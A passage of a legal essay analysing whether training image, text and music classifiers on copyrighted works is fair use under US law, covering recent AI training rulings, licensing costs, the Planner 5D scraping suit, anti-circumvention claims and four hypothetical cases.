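6. Fewer people bother to write spy novels, and copyright exists to encourage them.

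Alsup had declined to count this kind of harm two days earlier. He compared it to the competition that would come from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright law doesn't prevent. Chhabria answered that a schoolchild can't turn out countless books. The thirteen authors had hardly argued the point and had no evidence for it, so his remarks didn't decide the case. According to Mass Law Blog, a future plaintiff would need evidence that the defendant's own model turns out whole books of the plaintiff's kind, that large numbers of them go on sale, and that readers pick them.

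The market dilution argument fails for classifiers at the second step because they don't produce works that could compete with the ones they were trained on. A stop-sign detector can't take photographs, and a spam filter can't write emails. Courts also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, but even if every carmaker trained detectors on street photographs, the number of street photographs for sale would stay the same. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked evidence of dilution, whereas a photographer suing the maker of a detector would have no theory of dilution for evidence to support.

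Classifiers can still cost creators money. Suppose a picture agency orders its search results with a beauty grader, and the harbour photograph that scored 3.4 drops to page forty. Its photographer will lose sales to other photographers, but the grader has added no new photograph to the market. Under the Turnitin ruling, that kind of loss doesn't count against fair use.

Chhabria expected AI companies to have to pay authors because he thought dilution made the copying unfair, and unfair copying needs permission. Without dilution, a photographer can demand a licence only if there is some other market harm.

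He also rejected the argument that having to pay for copyrighted works would stop the technology, because Meta expected its generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a hospital training a classifier on scans of a rare tumour, because the hospital couldn't expect comparable revenue.

### How a classifier can take a sale

The other market harm is substitution, which a classifier can cause without producing any new work. If people buy a work mainly to get an answer, a classifier that gives them the answer can replace it. Westlaw's headnotes were that kind of work, as are field guides to birds and a wine critic's newsletter whose subscribers pay mostly for the scores. A developer could train a model on thousands of the critic's reviews to predict the score of any new bottle from its grape, region and year, and some subscribers would cancel.

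Like the maker of the bird app, the developer would reply that customers left for something copyright doesn't protect, in this case a number. That argument might well succeed under Alsup's approach, since he thought copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing.

It is less safe under Chhabria's approach, and here his dilution theory affects classifiers indirectly. The theory counts sales lost to outputs that infringe nobody's copyright, so a judge who accepts it for novels has less reason to ignore a newsletter's lost subscribers merely because the model outputs only a score. The Third Circuit took a similar step with ROSS, whose answers contained no headnotes. Chhabria also wrote that, where the first factor strongly favours the defendant, the owner can generally win only by winning decisively on market harm. The critic might manage that if enough subscribers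 had left, but an amateur photographer has no customers to lose to a detector.

Bruni argues that generative models have separated the question of whether a use is transformative from the question of whether it harms the market for the original. In the older technology cases, a use with a new purpose usually served a different market too, so it seldom took sales from the original. A chatbot can be highly transformative and still compete with the books it was trained on. Most classifiers still fit the older pattern, since they don't compete with the works they were trained on. Bruni also describes a harm she calls value extraction, in which a developer may take expressive value from works without contributing to the system that pays for them. She writes about language models, but the same complaint could be made about the maker of a beauty grader.

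### The Copyright Office's closed systems

The US Copyright Office published its report on generative training in May 2025, a month before the two rulings, and labelled it a pre-publication version. Bruni still cited it as a pre-publication version in 2026. Judges don't have to follow the report.

The report places training along a range. At the end most favourable to fair use is a model trained for research, or for a closed system that limits it to a task that doesn't substitute for the works. The report's example is a language model used for content moderation, a purpose different from the educational purpose of the articles and books in its training set. At the other end is a model built to produce outputs substantially similar to the works in its training set. The Office expected many uses to fall in between.

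Content moderation is a classifier's job, so this is the closest thing classifier developers have to official approval. But a system must fit both halves of the description. ROSS's engine was closed, in that it could only return passages from court opinions, but it did the same job as Westlaw. The wine model would have the same problem.

The Office also rejected the claim that language models make no expressive use of their training texts, reasoning that the models learn how writers select and arrange words. A language model used for moderation learns this too, yet the Office still put it at the end favourable to fair use. The Office must therefore have based that placement on what the finished system does, and the same reasoning would help a beauty grader as much as a spam filter.

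### The cases still waiting

Later rulings have come slowly. According to Bruni, nearly a hundred US copyright suits over generative AI were active in early 2026. In April, Dunning and Bepko (2026) wrote in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that dozens of the suits were moving towards decisive rulings. At the end of July, a table by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three fair use decisions on training: *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and the trial ruling against ROSS. The Third Circuit's decision followed in September.

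Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments in San Jose on 21 October over Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train Claude, but did not rule that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to the fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Record labels are waiting for a fair use decision in their 2024 suit against Suno, a music generator company. At the end of October, Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit, over more than 60,000 further recordings, until that decision (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

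Both disputes are largely about what the models produce, so a ruling either way may matter little to the maker of a detector. The New York litigation against OpenAI could matter more. In October, the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief there arguing that lost fees for training licences count as market harm. If Judge Sidney Stein agrees, and holds that they count even when the use is transformative, photo agencies could use his reasoning against any classifier. CCIA, a technology trade group that considers training fair use, called the litigation the most important opportunity so far to resolve the matter (*AI and Copyrights*, 2026). An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided both *HathiTrust* and *Texaco*.

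### Is a missed fee a loss?

A photographer who sues the maker of a stop-sign detector over a lost four-cent licence fee faces the circularity that troubled the judges in *Texaco*. The maker owed her the fee only if the copying wasn't fair, and whether it was fair depends partly on whether she lost money. Any copyright owner could claim the same kind of loss, including a novelist whose critic quoted three lines without paying.

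Chhabria avoided this circularity by applying a rule from earlier appeals court decisions that a lost fee doesn't count if the licence would have been for a transformative purpose. On market harm, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had mostly argued that a market for training licences existed or soon would. He called that irrelevant, because the law did not entitle them to that market. In a brief to Chhabria, Intellectual Property Law Professors (2025) had argued that "the desire to be paid for use does not create a market". Alsup assumed that such a market could develop and reached the same result. So the two judges disagreed sharply about dilution but both disregarded lost training fees, the one kind of harm that an ordinary photographer could claim against a classifier.

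As in *HathiTrust*, the developer gets the benefit of this rule only after the court has found its purpose transformative.

Copyright owners reply that a working market is evidence of harm, not just of a wish to be paid. The Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets for training already exist. If some developers pay for pictures and others take them, the sellers lose income and the price falls for everyone. An agency can show that its revenue has fallen without assuming anything about fair use. On this view, the circularity objection applies only to owners who claim losses in a hypothetical market.

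The reply is a good answer to the charge that the market is imaginary, but it doesn't show that the buyers needed permission. An agency that sells a training collection also supplies clean files, descriptions, signed releases from the people in the pictures and protection against lawsuits. One carmaker might pay for these even if copying the same photographs were plainly lawful, and another might pay only because its lawyers can't predict how a judge will rule. The sales still weaken any claim that licensing was impossible, because they are evidence that the developer could have paid.

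The Copyright Office thought the fourth factor would count against unlicensed copying where licences are available to meet a developer's needs, but that there is no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing can't be overcome. Bruni similarly warns judges against treating a speculative licensing market as real, or dismissing an emerging one merely because the use is transformative. Mills reads the ROSS ruling as settling the matter for copyright owners wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the Third Circuit had a simpler reason to rule as it did, since ROSS was selling a substitute for Westlaw.

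### What licences cost

The two book cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a licensing market exists. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The company then found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and that no organisation licensed those rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one named a price. Meta gave up after finding that a pirate library already held most of the books on offer. Anthropic's buyer sent publishers an email or two and let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon signed a deal with a major publisher.

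Pictures are easier to license in bulk, because agencies already hold rights in millions of them. Shutterstock was marketing collections to makers of image-recognition software before image generators became popular. Agencies usually negotiate prices privately, but Reuters published some in April 2024, mostly from deals for generative AI. Freepik, a stock-image company, had licensed most of its 200 million images at two to four cents each. Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, was discussing prices of five cents to a dollar per photograph. Defined.ai, a broker of training data, said buyers generally paid one to two dollars per image. A recognition model may need different pictures, so these prices are only a rough guide.

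They also assume a single seller. Suppose instead that a developer wants 1.28 million photographs, as many as in ImageNet, and that each belongs to a different person. For each photograph, somebody has to find the owner, write to them, check that they own the picture and record the answer. Assume this takes 20 minutes at $30 an hour, or $10 per permission.

| Where the photographs come from | Cost per photograph | Cost of 1.28 million |
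|---|---|---|
| One stock archive | 2 to 4 cents | $25,600 to $51,200 |
| A broker of training data | $1 to $2 | $1.28 million to $2.56 million |
| Separate owners, staff time only | $10 (assumed) | $12.8 million, before any fee |

The staff would need about 427,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one person's full-time work. If only one owner in five replied and agreed, the developer would have to contact 6.4 million people and spend $64 million. At Freepik's prices, each photographer would receive two to four cents. Renting the computers to train a ResNet-50 on the pictures would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

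The $10 per permission is the least reliable figure in this calculation. AI agents could now do much of the searching and writing, and at 50 cents per permission the bill for 1.28 million would fall to $640,000. But agents can't make people answer, and they would have nobody to write to about a photograph with no name attached.

For strangers' snapshots, asking permission costs hundreds of times what the permission is worth, so a court could reasonably find that no market exists. But a carmaker that needs 50,000 ordinary street scenes would pay $50,000 to $100,000 at one or two dollars each. It could hardly call that an insurmountable obstacle, so its fair use defense would have to rest on the purpose of its detector.

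## Do the source of the data and later uses of the model change the answer?

A carmaker that doesn't want to pay a stock agency for street scenes to train its detector will probably take them from websites. Even if the detector's purpose makes that copying fair, the carmaker can still lose a lawsuit over how it got the pictures, because fair use is a defence only to copyright claims. A model's purpose can also change. Engineers regularly build image generators with parts trained to recognise things, and classifiers from models trained to generate text.

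### Virtual furniture

Planner 5D, a Lithuanian company, runs a website where people design rooms by dragging virtual sofas, lamps and bathtubs onto a floor plan. Its files are also useful to engineers training software to recognise the inside of a house because, unlike a photograph, the file for a virtual room has to list its objects and their positions.

Judge William Orrick summarised Planner 5D's allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019). According to the company, computer scientists at Princeton University wrote a program that crawled its servers and downloaded 2,644 objects and 45,622 finished rooms, which the company calls scenes. They used the files for research on scene recognition and posted them on a public web page as a dataset called SUNCG. More than 99.9 per cent of the files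 were identical to Planner 5D's, and some still carried its trademark. Facebook then copied the dataset for a scene-recognition contest with cash prizes and for its own virtual environment, House3D.

Planner 5D sued Princeton and Facebook in June 2019 for copyright infringement and theft of trade secrets. Judge Orrick dismissed the whole complaint that November but let the company amend it. He dismissed the copyright claim because Planner 5D hadn't shown that it had registered its works or that, as a foreign company, it didn't need to. It also hadn't explained what was creative about its digital versions of ordinary furniture. The years and millions of dollars it stressed it had spent didn't make the works original.

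Planner 5D then registered its works, but the certificates gave 2019 as the year of completion, and Princeton had downloaded the files around 2016. In his *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss Copyright Claims* (2020), Orrick therefore dismissed those claims a second time. He also rejected for good the company's claim to the object library as a collection, because it had included every object it made and so had not selected among them.

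When the company applied again, the Copyright Office refused to register the works, but Orrick allowed the copyright claims to go ahead in *UAB "Planner5D" v. Facebook, Inc* (2021). Two years later he found that a "large portion" of the data "did not involve sufficient creativity to support a valid copyright", according to Law360's *UAB "Planner5D" v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

Meta and Princeton University's *Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) shows why creativity was such a problem for Planner 5D. The company's modellers worked from pictures of real products, and the results often matched to the centimetre. One bar stool was 48 cm across and 74 cm high, the same as the IKEA stool it depicted. The motion cites a 2008 appeals court ruling that denied copyright to digital models of Toyota cars because they were faithful copies. Developers of classifiers can use this argument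 against anyone who sells exact models of real things, since the accuracy that makes a virtual stool good training data also weakens its copyright. The argument won't help them against the amateur with the street photograph, because she chose her own angle and light.

Fair use first came up for decision in March 2025, near the end of the case, when Orrick said in a tentative ruling that he intended to deny Meta and Princeton summary judgment on copyright, trade secrets and fair use (MLex's *US judge likely to deny summary judgment motions by Meta, Princeton* (2025)). The defendants had argued that Planner 5D lacked evidence that the datasets were substantially similar to its works (MLex's *Meta, Princeton file replies for judgment in Planner 5D’s US data-scraping suit* (2025)). Yuan's *Planner 5D copyright case against Meta, Princeton likely to proceed, judge says* (2025) reported that the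 copyright claims were likely to go to trial. Instead the parties settled on confidential terms, and Orrick dismissed the case permanently on 13 May 2025 (Planner 5D, Meta and Princeton University's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order of Dismissal* (2025)).

Planner 5D's case over training recognition software came close to a fair use trial but ended without an answer. The tentative ruling is weak evidence against developers, because it would only have sent the question to a jury. The facts were also worse for the defendants than they would be for the developer of a stop-sign detector. Planner 5D said that it was building scene-recognition software itself, so it could have argued, like Thomson Reuters, that the defendants had used its work in its own market. The defendants could have replied that Planner 5D's customers came to its website to plan kitchens and would not use Princeton's software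 instead.

### Secrets, contracts and faces

The trade secret claims survived the 2020 ruling that removed the copyright claims. A company that sues over a trade secret must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant obtained it by improper means. Planner 5D alleged that each data file had its own web address, which users never saw. It believed Princeton's researchers had found the addresses by intercepting traffic between its software and its servers, and had then written a program to collect the files. Princeton replied that Planner 5D's website sent those files to every visitor's browser, which stored copies that anyone could open. Orrick wouldn't settle that factual dispute at such an early stage.

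Princeton's reasons for wanting the files don't affect any of these points. A jury could have found the copying fair and still awarded damages for the secrets. The risk is small for a developer who downloads photographs that their owners display openly, and much greater for one who extracts the database behind a website.

Many websites also have terms of service that forbid scraping, as Planner 5D's did. The company used the terms mainly as evidence that it had tried to keep its files secret, and didn't sue for breach of contract. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and the defendants argued that visiting a website doesn't mean agreeing to terms that are merely linked at the bottom of a page. The researcher who downloaded the files said she had never seen the terms.

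Meta has also argued the other side, suing Bright Data, a company that scraped public information from Facebook and Instagram for data products. In January 2024, the same district court ruled against Meta in its *Order Denying Meta’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, because Meta's terms didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data, describes the ruling in *California Court Issues Noteworthy Decision on Breach of Contract Claims*. A developer who opens an account, clicks "I agree" and then scrapes the site is in a much worse position. That developer might argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract term that only forbids copying, but courts disagree about when that argument succeeds.

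Face recognition can give the people in the photos a legal claim, separate from any held by the photographer or the website. A 2008 Illinois law requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how culpable the company was. People who appeared in IBM's face-recognition dataset sued under this law, and in 2020 a federal judge in Illinois refused to throw out their main claims. The photographers had released the pictures under licences that allowed copying, but this did not affect the claims of the people in them.

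### Getting past a lock

Some developers bypass technical barriers to get works. Section 1201 of the copyright title provides that "No person shall circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a protected work. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* that this provision appeals to people who sue scrapers because they can base a claim on the circumvention itself, even where they would struggle to show infringement or harm.

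Whether fair use helps a developer who bypasses a digital lock to copy works depends on the court. The Ninth Circuit lets an owner sue for circumvention alone, so a developer there could be liable for bypassing the lock even if the copying was fair use. The Federal Circuit, which mostly hears patent appeals, doesn't allow a circumvention claim by itself, so a developer there could argue that bypassing a lock to make a fair copy breaks no law.

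Section 1201 bans getting past barriers to seeing a work. It doesn't ban getting past barriers that only prevent copying, although it does ban selling tools for doing so (Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026)). A password plainly controls access. YouTube's "rolling cipher" is harder to classify because YouTube lets anyone watch a video but scrambles the address of the underlying file and keeps changing the method. A developer who wanted thousands of clips to train a gesture recogniser might have to unscramble those addresses.

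The music generator company Suno argued that the cipher only hinders copying, but in August 2026 Judge Saylor allowed record labels to add a section 1201 claim to their suit (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026). Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists two more 2026 rulings, in New York and California, that accepted such allegations. The California court thought it irrelevant that the public could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, fears that the statute is displacing copyright law wherever the content is public. All of these courts ruled only on what the owners had alleged, so whether the cipher actually controls access remains open.

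The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of 10,000 clips counted as a separate act, the developer would owe between $2 million and $25 million, even if no clip had any market value.

It is also unclear whether the owner of a clip can recover anything for how the clip is used after a developer circumvents its access controls. Apple (2026) has asked a California court to dismiss a circumvention suit or, failing that, to strike any relief for infringement or other use of the works after circumvention. Limiting relief this way seems the better reading of the provision, which is about access. If courts adopt it, a developer would be liable for the circumvention but could keep the classifier.

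Companies have also tried to use section 1201 to protect works that they don't own. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI company Perplexity. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit alleged that the two companies got past SearchGuard, Google's barrier against bots, and took pieces of Reddit's content from Google's results pages. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* objects that the copyright in Reddit posts belongs to the people who wrote them. Google also sued SerpApi, and a judge dismissed that suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile. Stoltz (2026) points out in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that journalists and researchers also need automated tools to study what people post online.

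Bypassing access controls can also weaken the fair use defence. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether pirated books needed a justification apart from the training, and the Third Circuit mentioned ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw but did not rely on them. For a classifier, the more serious problem is probably the unpaid access fee. A developer who gets past a paywall avoids a fee that ordinary readers pay, so the owner can point to a lost sale in an existing market without relying on a market for training licences.

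By contrast, fair use matters under section 1202 of the same title, which forbids people to remove copyright notices and similar information in order to help or hide infringement. A developer who crops watermarks and credits out of photographs might face a claim under this section. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that Meta's removal of such information couldn't have furthered an infringement, because the copying was fair. Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the Ninth Circuit also refused to widen section 1202 in September 2026.

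| Claim | What the plaintiff complains of | Does fair use answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Copying original expression | Yes |
| Removing copyright information (section 1202) | Removal that helps or hides infringement | Yes, by *Kadrey*'s reasoning |
| Circumvention (section 1201) | Getting past an access control | Probably not in the Ninth Circuit; perhaps elsewhere |
| Breach of contract | Breaking terms the developer agreed to | No |
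| Trade secrets | Taking protected secrets by improper means | No |
| Biometric privacy | Collecting face geometry without consent | No |

### Publishing the training set

Princeton's researchers trained on the rooms and also released them to the public. Copyright owners have a separate exclusive right to distribute copies. Anyone who downloaded SUNCG could open a file and look at the room, so Sag's principle wouldn't cover the release even if it covered the research.

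Researchers have a good reason to publish their data, since others need it to check or repeat an experiment. But a court would ask whether they needed to publish whole works. A list of web addresses, like LAION's, lets others collect the same pictures without the researchers handing out copies, although addresses stop working as owners delete the pictures. Researchers can also publish measurements taken from the works, or the trained model.

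A free dataset can also take the place of one that the owner wants to sell. A carmaker won't pay for 50,000 photographs of road junctions if a university has posted the same 50,000 for free. The owner's loss is similar to the loss when a rival copies a ready-made collection, which Lemley and Casey excluded from fair learning, but the university supplies every rival at once. Planner 5D alleged that unknown people had downloaded dozens of copies of SUNCG, or more, and Princeton couldn't get those back by taking down the page.

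Each party that downloads a dataset makes its own copy and has to justify it by its own purpose. Princeton could stress teaching and research, which section 107 lists as examples of fair purposes. Facebook would have had to defend a contest whose results it had secured the right to commercialise, according to Planner 5D.

### How a recogniser helps to draw a harbour

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021 after training it on about 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training moved the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and pushed the lists for mismatched pairs apart. To check whether a photo shows a stop sign, an engineer compares the photo's list with the lists for "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a tree" and picks the closer one. CLIP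 outputs only numbers, so it can't generate pictures.

Engineers nonetheless found that they could use it to steer a program that draws. One method, CLIP guidance, works as follows:

1. The user types "a harbour at sunset", and CLIP's text network turns the phrase into a list of numbers, t.
2. An image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures starts with random noise and produces a blurry first guess, x.
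3. CLIP's picture network turns the guess into another list, v(x). The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score s. A higher score means a better match.
4. The program calculates how s would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score: x + η∇s, where ∇s is the set of those changes and η is the size of the step.
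5. The generator removes some more noise. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the picture is finished.

In step 4, the program holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of what it did when training the stop-sign detector. Model inversion attacks on face classifiers use the same idea.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, used CLIP more simply. It took only the text network, whose output guides what the generator draws at every stage.

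Suppose a photographer's harbour picture was among the 400 million and in no other training set. The makers of Stable Diffusion never copied it. They copied CLIP's parameters, and the version they used has roughly 430 million, or about four bytes for each picture. Unless those parameters retain her expression, she has no claim against them for using CLIP, and they need no fair use defence on that point. (They do need one for the pictures on which they trained the generator itself.)

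She could still sue OpenAI, which did copy her picture. OpenAI could say it was building a recogniser, but it announced CLIP on the same day as DALL-E, its first well-known image generator, and used CLIP to choose the best of DALL-E's pictures. A court could fairly conclude that helping a generator was one of CLIP's purposes from the beginning.

Plaintiffs may try to cover such cases by defining their claims broadly. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, artists sued the makers of image generators on behalf of everyone whose work was "used to train any version of an AI image product". The photographer could argue that this definition includes her, because the product contains part of a model that OpenAI trained on her picture.

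Developers also use classifiers to choose training data for image generators. LAION used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't match their captions. It then trained a small model on top of CLIP to predict how much people would like a picture. The training data for this model included photographs that visitors to a photography contest website had rated from 1 to 10. The makers of Stable Diffusion used pictures that the model scored above 5 for the later stages of training.

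This is a real example of the beauty grader, and using it to pick the training set for an image generator makes it harder to defend as fair use. The market dilution argument doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier, but it could apply to this one because of the generator. The photographers would still have to show how much the grader contributed, for example by comparing the generator with one trained on randomly chosen pictures.

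### Can a harmless classifier excuse its base model?

Developers now often build classifiers by adapting a language model that can already write. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, labels messages to and from a chatbot "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of rules and names any rule broken. Meta made it by fine-tuning (further training) a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on about 14,000 labelled examples. That was enough because the base model had already learned English from about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

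Meta can easily defend copying 14,000 examples. The dispute is over whether the classifier's harmless purpose also excuses the copying that produced the 2 trillion tokens.

One answer is that courts should judge each use separately, as the Supreme Court did with the licence in *Warhol*. Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense* describes how Alsup did this with Anthropic's books, reaching different results for training and for the pirated library. On this view, Llama Guard does not excuse Meta's copying, because Meta copied the texts to build a model that writes and has to defend the copying on that basis. A company that trained a language model only to make moderation tools, and never let anybody generate text with it, would have a much better defence, because its only product would be a classifier.

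By the same reasoning, a small company that downloads Llama and turns it into a spam filter has copied none of the books, so it needs no fair use defence unless the downloaded parameters are themselves a copy of the books. If they are, the spam filter's purpose would support a fair use defence for the company's own copy of the parameters, but not for Meta's training.

The other answer is that courts should hold a developer to the purpose it claimed when it copied the works. Any infringement happens when the copy is made, so a court should ask what the copy was for at that moment. A university that collected photographs for recognition research couldn't rely on that purpose after selling an image generator based on them. The rule would also protect developers, since a copy that was fair in 2021 wouldn't become infringing if a stranger found another use for the model in 2022. Chhabria came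 fairly close to this view when he judged Meta's downloads by the training they were for.

If developers were bound by the purpose they claimed, they would learn to claim vague ones, such as "to advance artificial intelligence," that cover everything. Judging each use separately also leaves a gap, because a developer who reuses only a model's parameters makes no new copy of the works for a court to judge. This happened when engineers put CLIP into image generators.

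I would not expect a court to choose one answer for every case, since the two mostly deal with different acts.

A developer who trains a generator on a stored training set makes new copies, which need their own justification regardless of any conclusion about the earlier copies. If the developer reuses only the parameters, almost the only thing left to examine is the developer's original plan for the model.

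A court would need evidence on several points:

- Who copied the works? A company that only downloaded a finished model is in a different position from the one that trained it.
- What was the plan at the time? Grant applications, research papers, budgets and internal messages are better evidence than a statement written for the lawsuit.
- Did the later use require new copies of the works, or only the parameters?
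- Why did the developer keep the training set? Testing new versions of the same detector is a good reason, while keeping the photographs in case they become useful looks more like Anthropic's permanent library.
- How much does the new product depend on the old model? Engineers can remove or replace the part and measure how much worse the product becomes.
- Do the parameters retain anything specific to the plaintiff's work? For a rare photograph, the developer may have to run the memorisation tests.
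- Who else received the model, and on what terms? A developer who released a recogniser under a licence that forbids its use in generators can more easily say that the generator wasn't its purpose.

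## How would a court decide four typical cases?

A developer who follows all the scholars' recommendations may still not know how a judge will weigh the facts. The four invented disputes below illustrate how a court might do so. The odds are rough judgements because so few judges have ruled on training, and a good copyright lawyer might revise some of them by ten percentage points.

### Case A: stop signs in strangers' photographs

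A company downloads 50,000 street photographs publicly posted online. It uses them to train a stop sign detector, which it sells to carmakers. A photographer finds one of her photographs in the training set and sues.

The company makes money from the detector, which counts a little against it under the first factor. But the photographer took the picture to show people a street, and the car uses the detector to brake. After *Warhol*, those purposes should be different enough that the company doesn't have to explain why it needed her picture in particular. The second factor slightly favors her because the photograph is creative, though that rarely decides a case.

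Under the third factor, she will argue that the company needed only the sign but copied the whole scene. The company has a good answer, because a detector trained only on cropped signs would never learn what a junction without one looks like, and would brake for other red objects, such as awnings. The factor probably favours neither side, as in *Kelly*.

Under the fourth factor, the photographer can't show lost sales, because nobody will buy a detector instead of a photograph. Her only remaining harm is a lost licence fee of a few cents, which the judges in *HathiTrust*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would all have disregarded once they had found the purpose transformative.

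*Kelly* is the closest precedent, since the search engine also copied whole creative photographs for a different purpose. The company should win about nine times in ten. Most of the doubt comes from the licence-fee question, which judges in New York could still decide against the company.

Now suppose the photographs came from a firm that sells labelled road images to carmakers, and the company copied the collection without paying. The first factor now favours the firm, because the company used the collection for the purpose it was made for, training detectors. The fourth factor does too, because the firm can show that it sells the collection at a set price and that the company didn't pay. *Texaco* is now the closest precedent, and the company would probably lose four times in five.

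Its best remaining argument would be that the firm's copyright covers very little. If cameras bolted to a van took a picture automatically every ten metres, nobody chose the angle or the light, and a box marked "stop sign" records a fact. The copyright might then cover only the firm's selection of pictures. Planner 5D spent years on a similar problem.

### Case B: copied and machine-written essays

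A company gives schools two scores for every essay. The first measures how much of the essay matches the company's archive of student papers and novels. The second estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay, and comes from a classifier trained on the archived works and on essays by chatbots. A student and a novelist sue.

The Fourth Circuit more or less approved the matching score in the Turnitin case. The second score, which distinguishes human writing from a chatbot's, is harder to defend under the first factor. To produce it, the classifier has to learn how people choose and order words, and Judge Chhabria counted those choices as expression when Meta's model learned from them. But the company's product doesn't generate text, and checking whether a human wrote a novel is a different purpose from reading it. That difference should be enough for the first factor to favor the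 company.

The second factor favors the plaintiffs because the novels are creative and the student's paper is unpublished. It favors them only slightly, because the company doesn't publish the novels or the paper.

The third factor applies differently to the two scores. Matching needs every page, since a cheat may copy any of them. The classifier could probably learn what human prose looks like from a few pages of each novel, so the company should be ready to explain why it trained on whole novels. A judge may not care much, because the company already has a good reason to keep the complete novels in its archive.

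The classifier outputs a percentage, which no reader will accept in place of a novel, and the student has no buyer for the paper. The novelist can argue that publishers now sell training licences, and the company will cite *HathiTrust* in reply. Students wrongly accused of cheating because of the classifier have a serious grievance, but copyright law offers no remedy for it.

The company should win about nine times in ten on the matching score, and perhaps eight in ten on the classifier.

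The result would change if clicking on a match opened the whole novel. The company would then be supplying books to schools, much as TVEyes supplied clips to its clients. It could still provide scores, but its fair use defense would fail for the service as sold.

### Case C: a rival's captions

Photographers often place the same picture with several agencies. One agency wants software that tags its pictures so customers can search them. It copies a rival's captions for 200,000 pictures that both sell, along with the rival's list of categories, and trains a tagging model on them. Customers see only the tags.

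This case closely resembles ROSS. Both agencies use captions and categories to help buyers find pictures. TechSpot's *training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use* (2026) quotes Judge Montgomery-Reeves as writing that ROSS had trained its program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", and the agency that copied likewise trained its classifier to benefit its own platform. It could also have paid people to write captions for its own pictures, but it copied because that was easier, an excuse that the Third Circuit rejected.

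Suppose the agency had first asked the rival for a licence and been refused. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS acted in bad faith by getting the headnotes through a contractor after a refusal, according to Stevens & Lee. Authors Alliance (2025) argued in its brief that a refusal can't by itself show bad faith. That seems right, since people who think they need no permission often ask for it to avoid a dispute. The request would hurt the agency's case more under the fourth factor than as evidence of bad faith.

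The second factor helps the agency most. Captions are short and mostly factual, and copyright doesn't protect one like "Fishing boats, Cornwall". A longer caption, whose writer chose what to mention, is more like a headnote.

A court could decide either way on whether copyright protects the categories. In 1997 the Seventh Circuit held that a dental association owned the copyright in its catalogue of dental procedures. In 2004 the full Third Circuit refused to protect a manufacturer's part numbers because a fixed system generated them, leaving no room for choice. An agency's categories involve more choice than part numbers. The 2026 ruling doesn't help because it didn't cover Westlaw's index.

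On the third factor, the Third Circuit would probably treat each caption as a complete work and say that the agency needed none of them.

Buyers choose an agency partly for how quickly they can find a picture, so better tagging will win some customers from the rival. The rival could claim all three harms that Thomson Reuters claimed, which Sterne Kessler lists as lost customers, a lost lead in training its own AI tools, and a lost market for training licences. Thomson Reuters supported the last claim by pointing out that ROSS had paid a contractor for training data after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. The agency couldn't simply call these harms speculative, because Judge Bibas decided the fourth factor against ROSS for offering too little evidence that it wasn't building a substitute or that no licensing market could exist, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training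 Data Case* (2025).

The agency would lose about 90% of the time in the Third Circuit and about 80% elsewhere. If it won, the reason would probably be that a judge found most of the captions too slight for copyright protection.

If the agency used its tool only to detect abusive images, the same copying would probably be fair. The rival's captions would help the model learn what ordinary pictures show, so it could flag the ones that don't fit. The rival wrote its captions for a different purpose, and buyers don't change agencies because of how uploads are screened. The Copyright Office placed content moderation among the uses most likely to be fair. The agency might win three times in four, though this is less certain if the rival also sells its captions as training data.

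### Case D: moods from pirated music

A start-up downloads 50,000 recordings from a pirate site and pays listeners to mark each one as calm, sad, angry or cheerful. It trains a classifier on the labeled recordings and sells it to a streaming service, which uses the predictions to build playlists. The record labels sue the start-up.

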